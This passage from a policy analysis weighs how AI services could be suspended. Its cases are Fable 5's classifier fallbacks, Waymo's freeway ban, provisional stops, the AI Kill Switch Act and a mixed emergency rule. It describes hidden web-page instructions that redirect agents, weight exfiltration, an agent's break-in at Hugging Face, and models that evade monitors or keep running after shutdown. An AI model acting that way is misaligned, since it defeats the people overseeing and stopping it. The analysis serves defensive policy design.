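These figures include justified fallbacks, and Anthropic did not say how many were mistakes. If 4 percent of the sessions in the running example triggered a fallback, that would be 40,000 fallbacks a day, of which at most 10 would involve real misuse. A classifier this imprecise would be useless for suspending a whole service. It is more tolerable here because a user affected by a mistake usually just gets a somewhat weaker answer.

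Anthropic has since made its safeguards stricter in one field and looser in another. The cybersecurity classifier it added on July 1 to end the June shutdown flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company relaxed its biology classifier in August. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to release the model sooner. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In testing, this cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but did not publish how many it misses. Under a suspension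 rule that counted fallbacks, dangerous biology requests would have appeared to fall sharply, although only the classifier had changed.

Outsiders can also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Someone could therefore plant suspicious text on a web page so that conversations in which the model reads it switch to the weaker model. This would inconvenience users but not cut off their service, because they can remove the text and switch back.

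Anthropic charges for some of the requests it refuses, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 91 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost 91 cents. That wouldn't deter anyone who needed only 91 flags to suspend a service, but the charges would add up for an attacker who automated millions of attempts.

A fallback mostly moves load to other models at the same company. If an operator moved all its users to an older model at once, that model would need enough computers for the whole service. Some load may still reach rivals, because developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, and their software may then send the request to another vendor.

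### Waymo's freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended one use of Waymo's driverless taxis by barring them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the DMV as calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

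Waymo kept offering rides on city streets but extended its freeway pause beyond California, which the order did not require. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. The wider pause is some evidence against the premise that companies always delay, though Waymo acted only after a regulator had.

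People made these decisions in response to a few incidents that a count rule would probably have ignored. The narrow scope was practical because a car can detect whether it is on a freeway, and many passengers could still reach their destination by slower roads. An AI operator would find it harder to separate uses, since the same question may come from a defender or an attacker. Regions are easier to define, but users can hide their location with software.

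A narrow suspension also does not fix the problem that prompted it. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again. The new restriction will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles combine human judgement with a fast response. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. People make these decisions, but companies must prepare in advance to carry them out. An AI operator could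 likewise prepare a way to switch off each capability it might need to suspend.

### Provisional stops and gradual resumption

A provisional stop takes effect automatically but lapses unless a person confirms it. The service in the running example might stop at 1,100 flags and restart after an hour unless reviewers find that misuse has risen. If misuse has not risen, about 9 of the 1,100 flags are correct, compared with about 100 if it has risen elevenfold.

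If the reviewers read 100 flags chosen at random, they should find about one real case of misuse after a false trip and nine after a true one. If they confirm the suspension when they find at least four, they would wrongly confirm about 1 percent of false trips and wrongly end about 2 percent of justified suspensions. At two minutes a flag, ten people could finish in 20 minutes. These estimates assume that the reviewers can recognise misuse, which is often difficult with biology or cybersecurity.

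The review makes false trips much shorter, and many users would wait an hour rather than move to a rival. Companies that switch providers automatically would still leave within seconds. An outsider could cause another short outage the next day, but not a long one. The operator can game the rule more easily, because the service comes back if nobody reviews the flags. Keeping it off until somebody approves a restart would remove that advantage, but false trips would last longer when reviewers are slow.

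Gradual resumption avoids a sudden return of traffic, but the daily flag count is a poor indicator of misuse while few users are back. If a random tenth of users return, the service handles 100,000 sessions and, at normal levels of misuse, about 101 flags a day. The volume-based limit described earlier would then be 131 flags. If misuse were still eleven times its normal level, the expected total would be only 110, and the rule would trip on about 3 percent of days. Reviewers would be much more likely to detect the problem by reading the flags, since about 10 would be real instead of one.

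O'Brien and colleagues would have the company test its repair, perhaps with outside experts, before restoring service. Customers whose work affects safety could keep their access or return first, but this gives attackers a reason to target their accounts. In another of the researchers' hypothetical cases, a company shuts out even its approved customers because attackers could hack their accounts. In a more cautious approach to preparing for a return, Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists while commercial freeway rides are paused, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

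### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July, combines graded measures with an official's discretion. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

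- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down an AI system.
- A system's conduct, unintended by its developer or operator, kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

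None of these depends on a count of flagged requests. Thousands of people could ask for help with weapons without causing a covered incident, at least until somebody got hurt. The loss-of-control clause is so broad that it might include an agent that misunderstands its task and deletes the wrong files. The Secretary would have to decide what the clause covers.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June shutdown of Fable 5 and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI's models, but the bill may not cover either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could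 argue that the agent had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The Fable 5 case involved a jailbreak found by researchers, which doesn't clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

Coverage is also uncertain for new models. The bill applies to systems whose computing power would cost over $100 million, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a company could release a very dangerous model in January and not be covered until the next year. The Secretary could change these definitions by regulation.

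The sponsors describe a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the bill's wording is weaker. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the regulations, the Secretary must only consider requiring a wider set of measures for a credible risk:

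- slowing the system or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling a capability
- suspending the system or shutting it down
- moving work to a backup or an earlier version

The duty to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure is in the same part of the bill, but not in the section on emergency orders, which requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A Secretary could reasonably consider a hospital's dependence on a model when judging proportionality, but the bill does not require this. A Secretary can also issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, not on the basis of a credible risk alone.

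Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Because the order has no expiry date, the service stays off if officials do nothing, whereas a provisional stop would lapse. The bill's approach protects better against a company that delays, but it makes a mistaken order last longer.

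As of November 30, 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, newly elected as chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### A mixed rule

Graded measures may come too late in a fast emergency. If a company waits 20 minutes at each of three lower steps, it takes an hour to reach a full stop. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. Cutting the right network connection would stop the copying, but shutting down the public chatbot might not, even if the company did it immediately.

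A mixed rule could suspend a service immediately for a short list of severe events and respond to everything else in steps. The first three rows of this sketch are the severe events.

| Event | Automatic response | Decision for people |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights begin leaving the company's systems without permission | Disconnect the computers that hold them | When to reconnect |
| A deployed agent enters an outside system without permission | Stop that agent and others with the same setup | Whether to suspend the model for everyone |
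| A model keeps running after a shutdown command or disables its monitor | Stop that model everywhere | When to restart |
| A classifier flags a request for help with weapons | Block the answer or use a weaker model | Whether to ban the account or alert the authorities |
| The share of flagged sessions passes its limit | Use a weaker model for the affected topics | Whether to lift the fallback or suspend more, after reading 100 flags |

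An event belongs on the short list if software can verify it from logs, the damage could be done before a person responds, and the stop would prevent further damage. A suspected weapons request fails the first test because identifying one requires a judgement about content. The tiered circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents also reserve a full pause for the upper tiers, but they respond to market activity rather than a fixed list of events.

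After an immediate stop, the system should stay off until a named person approves a restart. If a high rate of flags triggers a fallback to a weaker model, the fallback should also stay in place until reviewers lift it, so that the operator can't restore the stronger model by ignoring the flags. If the fallback were triggered by mistake, most users would get somewhat lower quality on a few topics, and few would need to switch to a rival.

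People could still game this rule. An outsider might hide instructions on a web page that lead an agent into someone else's system, so the second row does not stop the whole service. An operator might weaken the log checks, but an auditor could test them by trying to copy out a dummy weights file. The list will also miss some emergencies, so several employees should have the power to stop a model by hand.

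The case for a mixed rule is based on reasoning rather than empirical results. The rule also works only while the operator controls access to the model. Once somebody has copied the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the operator can't suspend it.
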